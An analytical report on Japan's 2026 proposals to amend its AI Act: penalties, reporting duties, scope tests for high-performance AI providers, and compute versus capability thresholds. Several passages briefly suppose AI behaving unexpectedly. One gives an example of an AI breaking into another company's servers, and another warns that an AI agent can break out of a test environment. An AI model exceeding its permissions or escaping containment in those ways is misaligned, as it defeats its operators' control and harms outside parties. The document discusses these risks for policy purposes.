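All three companies made changes or promises around the time of the public requests, but each was also under pressure from elsewhere. OpenAI had announced its changes before the government wrote to it, Grok's output had improved before Onoda disclosed the request to X, and ByteDance was facing the Hollywood studios. The reports do not describe any change made only for Japan, or any that a company had resisted until the Cabinet Office asked. Either would be stronger evidence that the requests worked. The reports also do not describe any company giving the government a detailed account of its filters or of how many complaints it had received.

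There is no public case of the government formally naming a company as punishment for refusing to cooperate. The closest example was Onoda's statement at a press conference that X had not replied to a recent request. This update publicly identified X but included no finding that it had refused. The working group later left the names of uncooperative companies out of its outline. Officials may have doubted that they had a legal basis for publishing the names, or they may have wanted to keep those companies talking. In 2025 the government had discussed naming companies as a substitute for penalties, but it barely tried this, so there is too little evidence to tell whether it would have worked.

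The public cases are also a poor sample. A company that promptly answers a government letter and fixes the problem may never appear in the news, and neither may one that quietly refuses. All three known companies were foreign and had products that were attracting worldwide attention. Their behaviour therefore cannot show whether Japanese firms take legal duties unusually seriously, as the expert panels believed. It does lend some support to the electronics industry's objection that AI policy could not rest on the habits of domestic companies.

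The harm was also visible to outsiders in each case. Officials could see the copied characters on social media, and researchers could count the sexualised images without X's help, so they could check at least part of what a company claimed to have fixed. The three public cases do not show whether a company would volunteer information about a danger that outsiders cannot see, such as a weakness in a model's defences against misuse for cyberattacks.

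## Why the government decided that cooperation was not enough

The working group's reasons for wanting binding powers over AI companies come down to four claims:

1. Since 2026, high-performance AI has increased the danger of cyberattacks, of terrorism with CBRNE weapons (chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive) and of serious harm from AI that behaves unexpectedly.
2. Japan's laws deal mainly with people who use AI and put few duties on the companies that provide it.
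3. In an emergency the state needs information from those companies quickly, and they can turn down a voluntary request.
4. The European Union and California already impose duties on AI developers, so binding rules would no longer isolate Japan.

The case for enforceable duties holds only if the danger is real, existing law leaves a gap, and voluntary requests are too weak. The foreign laws matter less, since they mainly address the old worry that strict rules would put companies off Japan.

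### More capable models

According to 日本時事新聞, the group wrote in its draft outline of 18 November that concern about these dangers had grown since 2026. A subcommittee of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) had already described two specific cases in *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* (自民党, 2026), a white paper dated 19 May. Both involved Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. In November 2025 the company announced that it had detected and stopped what the LDP called the first large-scale cyber-espionage campaign in which AI did most of the attacking by itself. In April 2026 it emerged that Anthropic's new model, Mythos, could find large numbers of unknown vulnerabilities in major software on its own. The company kept it from general release for security reasons.

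An unknown vulnerability is valuable to an attacker because nobody has repaired it yet. Finding one usually takes skill and time, so a model that finds many with little effort could give a small group abilities that few attackers had before. Defenders can use the same model to look for the flaws first. The LDP recognised this but feared that attackers might find the flaws before defenders did, so it asked the government to help banks and infrastructure operators improve their security as such models came into use.

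By June the government shared this worry. With Mythos in mind, it released a draft revision of its AI basic plan that stressed the growing risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks, according to Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*.

In October the government added a measure of how fast AI was improving. A paper for a new council on AI and digital reform charted the length of task that an AI agent (a program that carries out a series of steps by itself) can complete with 80% success, measured by the time a human expert would need. 日本時事新聞 reported lengths of about one second in 2019, one minute in 2023 and three hours in 2026, and the paper put the doubling time at about seven months. The figures are rounded, but they suggest that progress has sped up, because going from one minute to three hours in three years takes between seven and eight doublings, or one roughly every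 five months. The paper also warned that recursive self-improvement, in which AI keeps improving itself, could advance dramatically.

The chart measures ability, not danger, because a three-hour task could be carrying out a break-in or writing a tax program. Still, a serious intrusion takes many steps, and an AI that loses track of its task after a minute cannot carry one out alone.

The two Anthropic cases are awkward evidence for a new Japanese law, because Anthropic did what a regulator would have wanted without any Japanese legal duty to do so. In one case it stopped the attack and told the public, and in the other it held back the dangerous model. The government can reply that it learned of both only because Anthropic chose to publish, and that a less careful company with a similar model could have kept quiet. This fear is reasonable but so far hypothetical.

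A duty on providers also does not stop attackers from switching to models that the duty does not cover. 日本時事新聞 reported that one issue raised at the working group's first meeting, on 28 October, was how to deal with open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) whose developer nobody can identify.

The evidence is thinner for the other two dangers, CBRNE weapons and unexpected behaviour. The examples that the government and the LDP have cited are mostly about cyberattacks. For the other two, they have relied more on how bad an incident would be than on cases that came close to one. The potential harm can justify precautions before an incident happens, but it does little to help officials decide which precautions to require.

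Japanese lawmakers traditionally look for facts that show the need for a law before they write one. The LDP subcommittee wrote that this approach had to change fundamentally because, with a technology moving this fast, lawmakers would start work only after a serious accident. It wanted them to update binding law continually instead. Shishido's 2024 warning about regulating with too little experience still applies. Frequent updates reduce the harm from mistakes, but companies then have to keep adapting to new rules.

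### Providers without a supervisor

The working group's secretariat divided those a law might cover into providers, who offer AI as a service, and users. For users, it thought criminal law and sector laws (laws for a single industry, such as banking) could handle much of the problem, with guidelines for the rest. It wrote that there were no comparable existing laws for providers, and proposed considering binding duties for them. A member had said at the first meeting that sector laws apply close to the point of use, so no rules cover the development and testing of models.

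The health ministry supervises hospitals and can regulate a diagnostic tool as a medical device. But the developer of the general-purpose model inside that tool did not make it for medicine, and banks, schools and game studios may use it too. No ministry supervises the model itself. This gap is wider for deliberate misuse, because a criminal group that asks a model for help breaking into a power company has no licence that a regulator could threaten to withdraw.

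Officials noticed this long before 2026. In May 2024 the government's AI Strategy Team (2024), in *「AI制度に関する考え方」について*, sorted companies dealing with high-risk AI into developers, providers and users. It thought that sector laws basically covered providers and users, and that the government should consider whether developers needed a law. The working group now describes providers as the ones not covered, mostly because it defines the term differently. In 2024 "provider" meant a company that built someone else's model into a product. The working group uses only two categories, so its providers include a developer that offers its own model to the public.

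Tonomura, Okada, Ikegai and colleagues made the same point even earlier, in a diagram in *責任あるAIの推進のための法的ガバナンスに関する素案*, a draft written for an LDP project team in February 2024. They drew sector laws around AI's uses and asked whether frontier models, the most capable ones, needed a law of their own. Tonomura, Okada and Ikegai now sit on the working group.

The government changed its mind because its view of the danger changed, not because of the legal gap. The gap already existed when the expert panels recommended a law without penalties in 2025, but it seemed tolerable then.

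Some members doubted that the gap was as wide as it looked. One opinion recorded in the minutes was that personal data law and sector laws could deal with part of the problem, and that the group should not treat everything as a risk for AI law to handle. This view has considerable merit. The absence of a dedicated regulator is not itself a harm, providers are already liable if they carelessly injure someone, and the state can ask a bank or power company to check the AI it buys. But these tools work poorly against a stranger who misuses a model, because no supervised customer is involved and a claim for damages comes after the event. The working group's decision to concentrate on cyberattacks, CBRNE weapons and dangerous malfunctions fits this reasoning better than a general law on AI risks would have.

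### Information in an emergency

The draft outline's argument about information is more practical. The working group wrote that when serious harm has occurred or may occur, it is "indispensable" for the government to quickly gather the information it needs from companies and work out its own response. Under Article 16, officials can only ask for that information, and some companies had already refused to provide it.

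The LDP wrote in May that Japan must not end up knowing less than other countries in an emergency. It said that Europe, the United States, China and others had wide powers to obtain information under AI-related and other laws.

Suppose an AI agent starts disrupting payment systems in several countries on a Friday night. Officials in Tokyo need to know which model is behind it, whether the developer can cut off access and which Japanese companies use the same service. The developer's lawyers, worried about lawsuits and breaches of confidentiality, may advise it to say nothing until Monday. If the law required an answer, the lawyers would also have to weigh the penalty for silence, and they could cite the legal requirement if customers complained about the disclosure.

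Shishido had also come to support some kind of legal duty. In a paper for the council's meeting on 22 October 2026, he considered the possibility that recursive self-improvement would destabilise society. He wrote that the government should actively collect information at home and abroad, receive information from developers as well as reports with a legal basis, and quickly tell the public its conclusions. This is compatible with his position in 2024, since a duty to report is one way for a state to gain experience before it decides what else to require.

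Compulsion might not produce better answers. A company that now briefs officials informally and at length might switch to short replies checked by its lawyers. Officials also need enough expertise to understand what they receive. The LDP asked the government to at least double the staff of the Cabinet Office's AI policy office and to build up AISI on the British model. Without those additional people, officials might not have time to read the reports they obtained under a new power.

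There is also some evidence that requests can work. The LDP wrote that requests from the government and the party had helped bring about certain improvements by foreign companies. Its list of meetings shows that on 26 February, thirteen days after Onoda's public criticism, TikTok's Japanese arm reported to the party on Seedance 2.0, made by its parent company, ByteDance. That delay may be acceptable in a copyright dispute, but it would be too long during the attack on payment systems.

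No published evidence so far shows that a company withheld information from Japan during an emergency. The known refusals prove that voluntary requests can fail, but the claim that they would fail in an emergency is a prediction. This is still the strongest part of the government's case, because an unnecessary duty to answer would burden companies fairly little, while relying on companies that then refuse would leave the state managing a crisis without knowing what caused it. The argument supports only powers to obtain information. A duty to make AI safe has to be justified separately, by the danger of the models and the gap in the law.

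### What the foreign laws change

The working group noted in the draft outline that EU and Californian law impose duties on companies that develop or provide AI. The EU's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025 and California's in January 2026, both after the expert panels had reported.

Japan could become isolated if developers think its rules are too costly, because they can launch their products there late or not at all. But for a developer that already has to prepare safety reports for Europe and California, a similar report for Tokyo adds little cost. The added cost stays low only if the Japanese rules resemble the foreign ones, which is why the working group wants them to be consistent.

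Here too, the case for making companies report is stronger than the case for Japanese safety duties. If developers already have to make their models safer for Europe, Japanese users of the same models get much of the benefit, so the same facts could support leaving regulation to others. But a report to European officials does not help Tokyo unless they pass it on, and they may not be allowed to.

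The foreign laws remove a reason against acting, but they are too recent to show that such duties prevent serious harm. The LDP was also ambivalent about them. In the same white paper, it complained that Japan had weaker powers than others and remarked that the Act's soft-law approach had served as a reference for rule-making abroad.

### From the white paper to the outline

The political process began with a much vaguer request. According to a Cabinet Office paper of April 2026, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told Onoda on 19 December 2025 to expand the AI basic plan by the following summer with investment targets, "institutional reform", training and a data strategy. A working group on the social framework then met four times in February and March to discuss institutional reform. The term can mean loosening rules as well as tightening them, and Takaichi did not mention penalties in her instruction.

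Between October 2025 and April 2026, the LDP's subcommittee heard from officials, companies and researchers, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. On 19 May it asked the Cabinet Office to consider more effective measures, including penalties, against "malicious" businesses that did not comply with requests under Article 16. In the meantime, it wanted the government to make active use of the article as it stood. It also wanted officials to keep considering whether developers and providers of AI that society depends on should have to report on their safety arrangements.

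The government's draft basic plan in June still relied on closer cooperation with foreign agencies and AI developers to deal with misuse. Seven members of the Regulatory Reform Promotion Council, which advises the government mainly on removing obstacles to growth, were more open to new rules. Their opinion of 29 June, *成長戦略の実現に向けた AI 時代の規制・制度改革に関する意見* (Ochiai, Nakamuro, Ashizawa and colleagues, 2026), called for regulation to be modernised and not just relaxed, with new or stronger rules where the risk warranted them.

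On 22 October, the chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, asked Toshiharu Furukawa, the minister for AI strategy, to review the AI Act and related laws and to strengthen AISI. Four days later, officials told the expert panel overseeing the working group that the group would prepare for the possibility that misuse or unexpected behaviour of high-performance AI would seriously endanger people's lives, according to 日本時事新聞's *政府のAI戦略専門調査会、2030年の「AX」像の試案を提示 AI法改正の議論や指標づくりへ作業部会* (2026).

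When the group first met on 28 October, the state minister Akihisa Shiozaki told it that a "flat" debate about whether to tighten or relax regulation was no longer enough. On 9 November Takaichi joined an international conference on AI security hosted by the French government and, as Furukawa told reporters the next day, said that Japan would go ahead with a review of related systems, including the AI Act. The secretariat presented its first proposal for binding duties on 11 November, and the draft outline followed a week later. The government's AI strategy panel outlined the bill on 27 November. *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* reported that the authorities apparently had OpenAI and Anthropic in mind.

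The process took thirty days from the group's first meeting, compared with about six months for the study group that prepared the 2025 Act. The speed makes sense if the danger is as urgent as the government believes, but it left little time to test the objections.

The LDP had asked for penalties against companies that ignored the government's requests, but had only wanted officials to keep studying reports on safety arrangements. By November the working group went further, proposing a legal duty to take safety measures. Kihara and Takaichi supported a review of the law in their published remarks, but those remarks do not show that either asked for penalties. The LDP's subcommittee pushed for penalties first, followed by the working group and its secretariat.

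These two groups overlap. Ikegai and the lawyers Okada and Tonomura, who wrote the 2024 draft, also belonged to the subcommittee's own working group, so their agreement in both places counts as one opinion. This does not make it wrong, and they clearly know the subject well, but the Cabinet Office's group was not independent of the 2024 draft. The group's other members include the chief executive of the AI company ABEJA and Naganuma of NEC, who leads a group on international strategy at Keidanren, Japan's main business federation.

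The minutes are anonymous, so outsiders cannot tell which members hesitated. Some warned that companies would hold back if they could not tell whether the law applied to them. Others feared that rules the state could not enforce abroad would burden only domestic firms. But there were also suggestions that the group consider emergency orders and direct penalties where public safety was at stake. The companies were divided too. Anthropic's Japanese arm supported binding rules for developers of the most advanced models, while Google warned against a rigid approach.

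### How much of the light touch remains

In its draft outline, the working group wrote that the 2025 Act's basic policy of promoting AI research and use does not need to change, and that regulating the development or use of AI as such is "not appropriate". It also rejected a single law for AI risks in general. New legal duties would apply only where existing law cannot handle an unknown risk, or where harm on an unprecedented scale has become a concrete possibility.

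A government about to regulate could be expected to say such things, so its changes to other laws are better evidence, and these have been moving towards fewer restrictions. The Diet amended the personal data law on 10 July 2026, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan eases privacy rules to boost AI development* (2026). In late November the Regulatory Reform Promotion Council began work on easing rules that hinder AI and self-driving vehicles, with recommendations due around May 2027, according to News On Japan's *Japan Discusses Regulatory Reforms to Promote AI*. *Japan plant umfassende Gesetzesreformen für den Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz* (Ziegler, 2026) reported on 5 December that the government planned to review more than 16,000 laws and rules to make way for AI.

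| Area | Change | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data | Businesses can collect and provide it without consent, solely for statistics or AI development | Enacted in July; takes effect within two years of promulgation |
| Data held by the state | Certified companies can use it, for example to develop self-driving vehicles | Enacted in July |
| Walking robots | New police standards for trials on public roads | Issued in August |
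| Images from public health screening | One doctor could read them instead of at least two, if accuracy holds up | Under study at the health ministry |
| Work reserved for licensed professions | The government would clarify how much of it AI may do | Panel first met on 24 November; principles due by the end of the year |
| Other laws and rules | Review of more than 16,000 that may impede AI | Planned |

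Officials intend to check 16,000 rules, but that figure doesn't show how many they will change, and some changes may be trivial, such as dropping a requirement for a paper form. The principles behind the review matter more than the number. According to 日本時事新聞, the government's October paper proposed using advanced technology "in principle" where it does significantly better than people. The paper also proposed allowing, in principle, trials that gather data for AI development, provided they were safe.

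The amended data law goes further than any other change made so far. Its exemption from consent covers even criminal records, race and medical history, although some opposition parties wanted to exclude such data. In return, the Diet introduced a financial penalty, equal to the unlawful profit, for obtaining or using personal data illegally. The penalty applies only to serious cases that affect more than 1,000 people, because businesses feared that a broader one would discourage legitimate use.

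The working group wants a similar approach for AI, with wide freedom for most companies and penalties in a small number of serious cases. The Constitutional Democratic Party, Komeito, Sanseito and the Communists voted against the data bill because they thought it might harm the public, and opposition parties said its penalties were too weak. If they take a similar view of the AI bill, the government could face more pressure in the Diet to strengthen it than to weaken it.

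Kihara's instructions in October show the same order of priorities. He set year-end deadlines for a picture of how AI would change Japan, reform principles and a plan for speeding up adoption. He gave no date for the review of the AI Act, and the government intended to work out the details of stronger AI governance only after the New Year. The working group has moved faster than that timetable suggested.

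The government has reason to keep promoting AI, because adoption is still low in some industries. 日本時事新聞 reported that in a July 2025 survey of about 96,000 workers, only 8.9% of those in health and care and 12.4% of those in logistics and transport said their workplace had introduced or was trying out generative AI. Takaichi said on 1 October that using high-performance AI was indispensable to her growth strategy.

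Japan's approach is becoming lighter for a hospital or a trucking company, but the planned bill would be a real change for providers of the most capable models because it would introduce penalties for defying the government. The working group's assurance that the basic policy need not change is accurate for most of the economy but understates the change for these few companies.

The loosening may even strengthen the argument for the new duties. If thousands of hospitals, offices and vehicles come to depend on the same few models, a fault in one model will affect many more people. The LDP raised this problem in May, noting that Japan's plans for specialised AI and robots depend on underlying models whose safety somebody has to ensure. The government could also reduce the danger by adopting AI more slowly, but neither the LDP nor the working group has proposed that.

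## Which AI services and companies would be bound

The working group wants binding duties for only a small part of the AI market. On 11 November 2026, its secretariat presented a four-cell grid that sorts AI by performance and type of risk. 日本時事新聞 reported that the secretariat saw a strong need for hard law in one cell and would leave the other three to existing laws and guidelines.

| | Specified risks | Other risks |
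|---|---|---|
| AI above a certain performance level | Strong need for hard law | Existing laws and guidelines |
| All other AI | Existing laws and guidelines | Existing laws and guidelines |

Older rules would therefore still govern much of what a powerful model does. If such a model falsely accused someone of a crime, the victim would still have to rely on defamation law. The new duties would also not cover a weak model that helped a teenager write a simple virus, because the model would not meet the performance test, even though it poses a specified risk.

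The AI Strategy Team had drawn a similar grid in its May 2024 paper. The team thought the state should avoid regulating low-risk developers, since many were start-ups and researchers. It suggested aims for a possible law on high-risk developers, ranging from protecting basic rights to managing technology with both civilian and military uses. The 2026 grid still exempts small developers, but it also limits what the law could require of large ones.

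The government's guidelines for AI businesses would still apply to companies outside the top-left cell. The communications ministry began updating them on 30 October, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI事業者ガイドライン、来年3月に更新版 AIエージェントの権限や停止の対策を体系化* (2026), and the new version is due in March 2027. It would set out precautions for AI agents and robots, such as giving them as few permissions as possible and stopping them when something goes wrong. So a company with a mid-range agent would get only advice about unexpected behaviour.

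### The specified risks

The working group's draft outline of 18 November limited the specified risks to types that had become especially prominent since the Act was enacted. 日本時事新聞 described these as serious disruption to society caused by people misusing AI for cyberattacks, CBRNE terrorism or similar acts, or by AI behaving unexpectedly.

The misuse half of this definition is fairly clear, although the bill would have to settle what counts as "similar". Unexpected behaviour is harder to pin down because software routinely does things its makers didn't expect. A Kyodo report relayed by the Chinese site IT之家 gives the example of an AI that breaks into another company's servers without anyone intending it to. Whether that disrupts society depends on the consequences. Wiping one shop's order book hardly would, but stopping payments at several banks would. Many real accidents would fall between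 these, and the published accounts of the outline give no threshold for the number of victims or amount of damage.

The short list is consistent with the warning at the first meeting that AI law should not try to address every risk, and it makes the law easier to write and obey. It also means that a serious and widespread harm can involve a very capable model without triggering any of the new duties.

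### Performance and use in Japan

The draft outline sets two tests for a provider. The first is a performance test, under which the AI must be capable of playing a central role in causing serious harm. A model that finds an unknown flaw in a power company's software and writes the code to exploit it would play that role, while a translation program used to polish a fraudulent email would contribute little to the attack.

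This test makes the two sides of the grid less independent than they look. The group defines high performance by the harm an AI could do, so a model that writes excellent novels but has no ability in computing or chemistry would presumably not count as high-performance. That is sensible, but officials cannot set the performance level until they have decided which dangerous tasks matter.

The second test is use in Japan. The working group reasoned that a Japanese law should cover only services that could cause serious harm in Japan, and that providers must be able to tell that they have a legal duty. It therefore thought it reasonable to look at how much people in Japan use a service. The group wrote that the law should cover a service they use "to a certain extent", even if the provider is foreign. This test does not settle whether Japan could enforce the duties abroad.

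The group has not published a figure for this test either. Kyodo described the covered companies as having a certain number of users in Japan, but which companies qualify would depend on whom officials count as a user. A developer may sell access to its model to only two hundred Japanese companies, whose own products reach millions of people. That developer would look small if officials counted only its customers and very large if they counted everyone who relies on the model. Counting everyone fits the purpose of the law better, although the developer may not know how many people its customers serve.

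A threshold based on user numbers could also miss the models that worry the government most. Anthropic kept Mythos from general release because of the danger that people would misuse it. If the company had given access to twenty organisations in Japan, the model might have had too few users to meet the threshold.

The amount of use in Japan also does not show how much danger Japan faces. A criminal in another country can attack a hospital in Osaka with a model that nobody in Japan has ever used. The use test is much better for its other purpose, identifying companies with enough business in Japan to know that Japanese law concerns them. The outline gives both reasons for the test, but they justify covering different companies, so the bill will have to follow one of them or make exceptions.

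### Would the state designate providers individually?

Each company could decide for itself whether it meets the two tests, or the government could decide and notify the companies. Faisal (2026), in *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth*, reported that the amendment would designate AI developers as "specified service providers" based on the number of users they have and the performance of their products. Faisal lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek as within scope if people in Japan use their services to a certain extent.

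The evidence for designation is thin. Neither *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* nor Kyodo mentions it when describing the outline of 27 November, and it is also absent from 日本時事新聞's detailed account of the earlier draft. Jiji refers only to providers of advanced AI services. Kyodo confirms the two criteria, users in Japan and high performance, but a law could apply them without giving anyone the power to designate. Faisal's report may be right, since short news stories leave things out, but until the government publishes a bill, it is safer to treat designation as only a reported plan.

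Designation would be a sensible plan, given the working group's worry that unclear scope would make companies hold back. Unclear scope would trouble OpenAI very little, because it can assume that any such law covers it. But a smaller developer near the limit of the law's scope might delay a larger model or pay lawyers to learn that it had no duty. The draft outline answered this concern by calling for predictability and clear criteria. Companies that received a letter of designation would know they were covered and, provided the duties apply only after designation, all others would know they were not.

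Japan has used this method before. Under a 2024 law on competition in smartphone software, the Fair Trade Commission designated Apple and Google in March 2025, and the law's main duties apply only to designated companies. Phone operating systems gain users over years, but an AI developer can release a much more capable model overnight, and officials would need time to test it, count its users and complete the paperwork. A dangerous model could be on sale for months before its provider had any special duty. The bill could shorten this delay by requiring companies to notify the government when they approach the thresholds, but companies would then again have to judge how close they are.

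The state would also have to decide whether to designate companies or particular services. Google offers many AI services, few of which could play a central role in a cyberattack. The performance test in the draft outline is based on what an AI can do, which suggests duties for particular services, but Faisal describes the designation of companies. A company-wide duty would be simpler to administer and harder to avoid by moving a model to a new product, but it could needlessly burden harmless services.

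### Compute or measured ability

The working group had foreign examples to consider for the performance test. EU and Californian law use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took 10^25 operations or more. California and some other American states set the threshold for a "frontier model" at 10^26. The AI Strategy Team cited an estimate of 2 × 10^25 for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023. On that estimate, GPT-4 would be above the EU threshold but below the Californian one.

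A compute threshold has a large practical advantage for companies, because a developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts and check it in its own records afterwards. A start-up planning a model with 10^23 operations would know that it was far below both thresholds. This is the best argument for a compute threshold for anyone worried that unclear rules will discourage investment.

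One member argued at the first meeting that the compute needed would fall in future, so the law would also need categories based on measured ability. Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less training. If the compute needed for a given ability fell by two thirds each year, an ability that first took 10^26 operations would take fewer than the Californian threshold within a year and fewer than the European one after a little over two years. The newer model would be just as dangerous as the old one, and more companies could afford to train it.

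In 2024 the government's AI Strategy Team warned that a model's size might not match its performance, and suggested considering size together with use and other factors. Developers can also make a model more effective without adding much training compute, either by training a small model on a larger one's answers or by connecting a finished model to other software.

Testing a model's abilities directly fits the law's purpose more closely. A tester could give a model a copy of a company's network and see whether it can break in. But the result depends on the model's tools, the number of attempts it gets and the tester's skill. The same model can fail a test one month and pass it the next because someone has found a better way to use it. Developers would also learn whether they have a legal duty only after paying for training. For biological or chemical weapons, checking whether a model's instructions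 work could be dangerous, so testers have to rely on indirect evidence.

The member asked for measured ability as well as compute, and using both looks better than using either alone. A compute threshold could determine which models need testing, and the test results could determine which providers have duties. The state would still need a way to cover an unusually capable model trained with compute below the threshold. EU law lets the European Commission designate such a model, and the number of users is one factor it considers.

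A fixed numerical threshold in a statute would become outdated. The AI Strategy Team proposed in 2024 that a law could state the basic duties while a specialist body such as AISI worked out the details with industry. That would make the threshold easier to update, but a company planning a model that takes a year to build can rely less on a threshold that officials can change freely. Kyodo reported that the government has not yet settled the detailed criteria.

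### Five cases near the line

A Japanese company that builds a customer service tool on another company's model is an AI service provider under the working group's definition, because it offers information processing with AI as a service. But the group thought it reasonable for the upstream provider of the model to take the safety measures. In the draft outline, it called for careful consideration, for the sake of innovation, of whether to impose the same duties uniformly on a company that merely embeds an AI whose safety the law already ensures. A company offering an ordinary customer service tool would therefore probably avoid the full duties, although the group left room for lighter ones.

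The reasoning holds only while the upstream provider is under a duty and its safeguards still work. If the provider has too few users in Japan to meet the use test, nobody in the chain may have a duty. The Japanese company might also weaken the model's refusals by retraining it, or give it control over machines the provider did not anticipate. The outline's concern is for companies that merely embed a model. A company that makes such changes is at some point doing more than embedding, but the published accounts do not explain where that point lies.

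The working group would consider excluding services whose specifications make them low-risk, for instance because they are specialised for a particular use. A system that only reads X-rays is a good candidate, since the rules on medical devices can already cover it. But specialisation alone should not be enough. A model that only designs proteins is also specialised, and someone might use it to make a pathogen more dangerous. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, set an interim reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained on biological sequence data, a thousandth of the 10^26 threshold for general models. The outline's wording also allows riskier specialised models to be treated differently, because the ground for exclusion is low risk and specialisation is only an example of what can make a service low-risk.

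The published accounts of the outline do not address open-weight models released anonymously. A company in Tokyo that runs such a model on its own servers and sells access offers a service, so it could meet the definition of an AI service provider. If people download the model and run it on their own computers, nobody is providing a service to them, and Kyodo reported that the penalties would not apply to users. Criminal law could still punish anyone who used the model to carry out an attack, but no company would have a duty to prevent it.

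An open-weight model with a known developer is also difficult to regulate. A law aimed at services could cover DeepSeek's own chatbot if enough people in Japan use it. But DeepSeek also publishes models for anyone to download, and it is doubtful whether offering a file counts as offering information processing. Once people have the file, they can remove many of the safeguards, and the developer cannot take it back. If the bill binds only the hosted version of a model, over which the developer still has some control, determined attackers can use the downloadable version instead.

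The secretariat's papers of 11 November left open how to treat the research, development and service stages. Kyodo noted that day that the government still had to discuss whom to regulate, because companies now divide the work between basic research, foundation models and services for users. The later focus on AI service providers makes the answer fairly clear for a new company that is still training or testing its model. An unreleased model has no users in Japan, so a developer with no other product would fail the use test, even if its model could give workable instructions for a nerve agent.

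The case of a company that already provides a covered service is much less clear. Its duties could apply only to the models it has released, or also to the one it is testing for next year. The second reading would be more useful, because thieves can steal an unreleased model and an AI agent can break out of a test environment. Duties limited to released models would still influence development somewhat, since a company has to build and test its safeguards before launch, but they would not require the company to protect a model it never released.

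**People use an image generator to make sexual deepfakes.** This is the clearest case under the plan, though the result may disappoint victims. It falls under "other risks", however capable the model is and however many people use it, because sexual images of real people are neither a cyberattack nor CBRNE terrorism, and a generator that produces the picture a user asked for has not behaved unexpectedly. Criminal law would still apply to the person who made or spread the images. Another law, which the Diet passed in May 2024, requires large online platforms to respond faster to harmful content and be more open about how they handle it, but it covers the platforms where people share the images, not the tools that make them.

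The new safety duties would therefore probably not have applied to the misuse of Grok or the copyright complaints about Sora 2 and Seedance 2.0. In all three of its known public disputes with AI companies, the government would still have had to rely on voluntary cooperation, which it now considers inadequate for more dangerous cases.

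## Which duties and powers would carry penalties

Under the working group's outline, the state could punish a provider of high-performance AI for disobeying an order and, very probably, for refusing a formal demand for a report. It could not punish a provider simply for having an unsafe product. A company with weak safeguards would first receive a recommendation to improve them, and it would face no penalty if it did. Companies could still ignore guidance and advice under Article 16 without committing an offence.

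Parts of this section are less certain than others because the plan changed between 11 and 27 November and several details, including the maximum fine, come from a single news report. The government has not yet published a bill.

### Direct and indirect penalties

A direct penalty punishes harmful conduct itself. Under Japan's Water Pollution Control Act, for example, a factory that discharges waste water above the legal limits commits an offence even if no official has warned it. Under an indirect penalty, a company commits an offence only if it fails to do something an authority has told it to do.

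Japan's personal data law punishes some violations directly and others only after someone disobeys an order. An employee who sells a stolen customer database commits a crime at once. If a company stores its customers' data carelessly, the data regulator can recommend better security and then order it, and the company becomes liable to punishment only if it disobeys the order.

The working group chose indirect penalties for AI in its draft outline of 18 November. According to 日本時事新聞, it wrote that the state needs a power to gather information, companies need a matching duty, and penalties have to enforce both. It rejected direct penalties for what companies do or fail to do in developing and using AI. This fits its wider view that the law should not regulate AI development or use as such.

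The state of the technology also favours indirect penalties. A regulation can set a numerical limit for cadmium in a factory's waste water, but nobody has a comparable number for the safety of a language model. Japan's Constitution does not allow criminal punishment under a rule so vague that people cannot tell what it forbids. An order can turn a vague duty into a specific one, such as blocking a certain type of request by 1 March.

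Indirect penalties may also make companies more candid. If weak safeguards were themselves a crime, a company that reported an accident might be confessing to an offence, and its lawyers would tell it to write as little as possible. Under the outline, it could admit that a filter had failed without risking punishment for the failure, though the victims might still sue.

The drawback is that a company faces no penalty for its first breach. A provider could spend less on safety and improve only when officials noticed, so the system depends heavily on how often they check and how well they test. The system is also slower than a direct penalty because the government has to go through several steps before it can punish anyone.

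### How the plan changed in November

On 11 November the secretariat proposed a duty to take safety measures, reporting by companies to the state, and powers to make recommendations and issue more forceful orders. According to 日本時事新聞, only disobeying an order would carry a penalty. Kyodo reported the same day that the government planned to issue orders, where necessary, to companies that refused to cooperate after a problem occurred, and was considering penalties for those that disobeyed.

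The draft outline of 18 November was stricter about reporting. It split reporting into a duty to report serious harm and a legal power to require companies to report, called report collection. It listed penalties for breaching the reporting duty as well as for disobeying orders. It also added a wider role for AISI.

This draft was inconsistent about whether companies would be penalised for ignoring recommendations. Its list of what the law should contain mentioned penalties for breaching the reporting duty and orders. But 日本時事新聞 reported that, in explaining indirect penalties, the group wrote that they would apply to companies that did not comply with a demand for a report or a recommendation to take measures. Read literally, that would make ignoring a recommendation an offence, and the power to issue orders would have little purpose because recommendations would already be binding.

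Press accounts of the outline of 27 November resolve the inconsistency. *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* mentions punishment for businesses that do not obey orders. According to Kyodo, the government would recommend improvements if it judged a company's measures insufficient, and issue an order if the company ignored the recommendation. A company that still refused would face a penalty. Ignoring a recommendation would therefore lead to an order, not directly to a penalty. The sentence in the earlier draft was probably shorthand for the whole process.

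The same accounts are less clear about reporting. Jiji mentions only the penalty for disobeying orders. Kyodo wrote that penalties would apply to companies that failed to take required safety measures or report serious accidents, but it explained the steps only for safety measures. Neither suggests that the group dropped the separate penalty for reporting. Faisal also reported that the bill would penalise false reports. It would be strange to punish false reports but not refusals to answer, because a company with something to hide would then not answer. The most likely reading is that refusing to answer a formal demand, or answering it falsely, would be an offence even without an order.

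### Today's tools and their proposed counterparts

The table matches the tools in the Cabinet Office's summary of the current Act with the working group's proposals, although some matches are loose.

| Current tool, without penalty | Proposed counterpart | Penalty for a breach of the proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to cooperate (Article 7) | Duty to take safety measures | Only after the company disobeys an order |
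| None | Duty to report serious incidents | Yes in the draft of 18 November, but possibly only after an order |
| Information request (Article 16) | Report collection | Yes, most likely without an order |
| Investigation (Article 16) | On-site inspection, according to Faisal | Not reported, though Japanese laws usually punish refusal |
| Guidance (Article 16) | Recommendation | None, but it can lead to an order |
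| Advice (Article 16) | None | Advice would remain free to ignore |
| None | Order | Yes |
| Public warning, on the government's reading of Article 16 | Naming, according to Faisal | Naming would itself be a consequence of defiance |
| Voluntary testing by AISI | Wider role for AISI | None reported |

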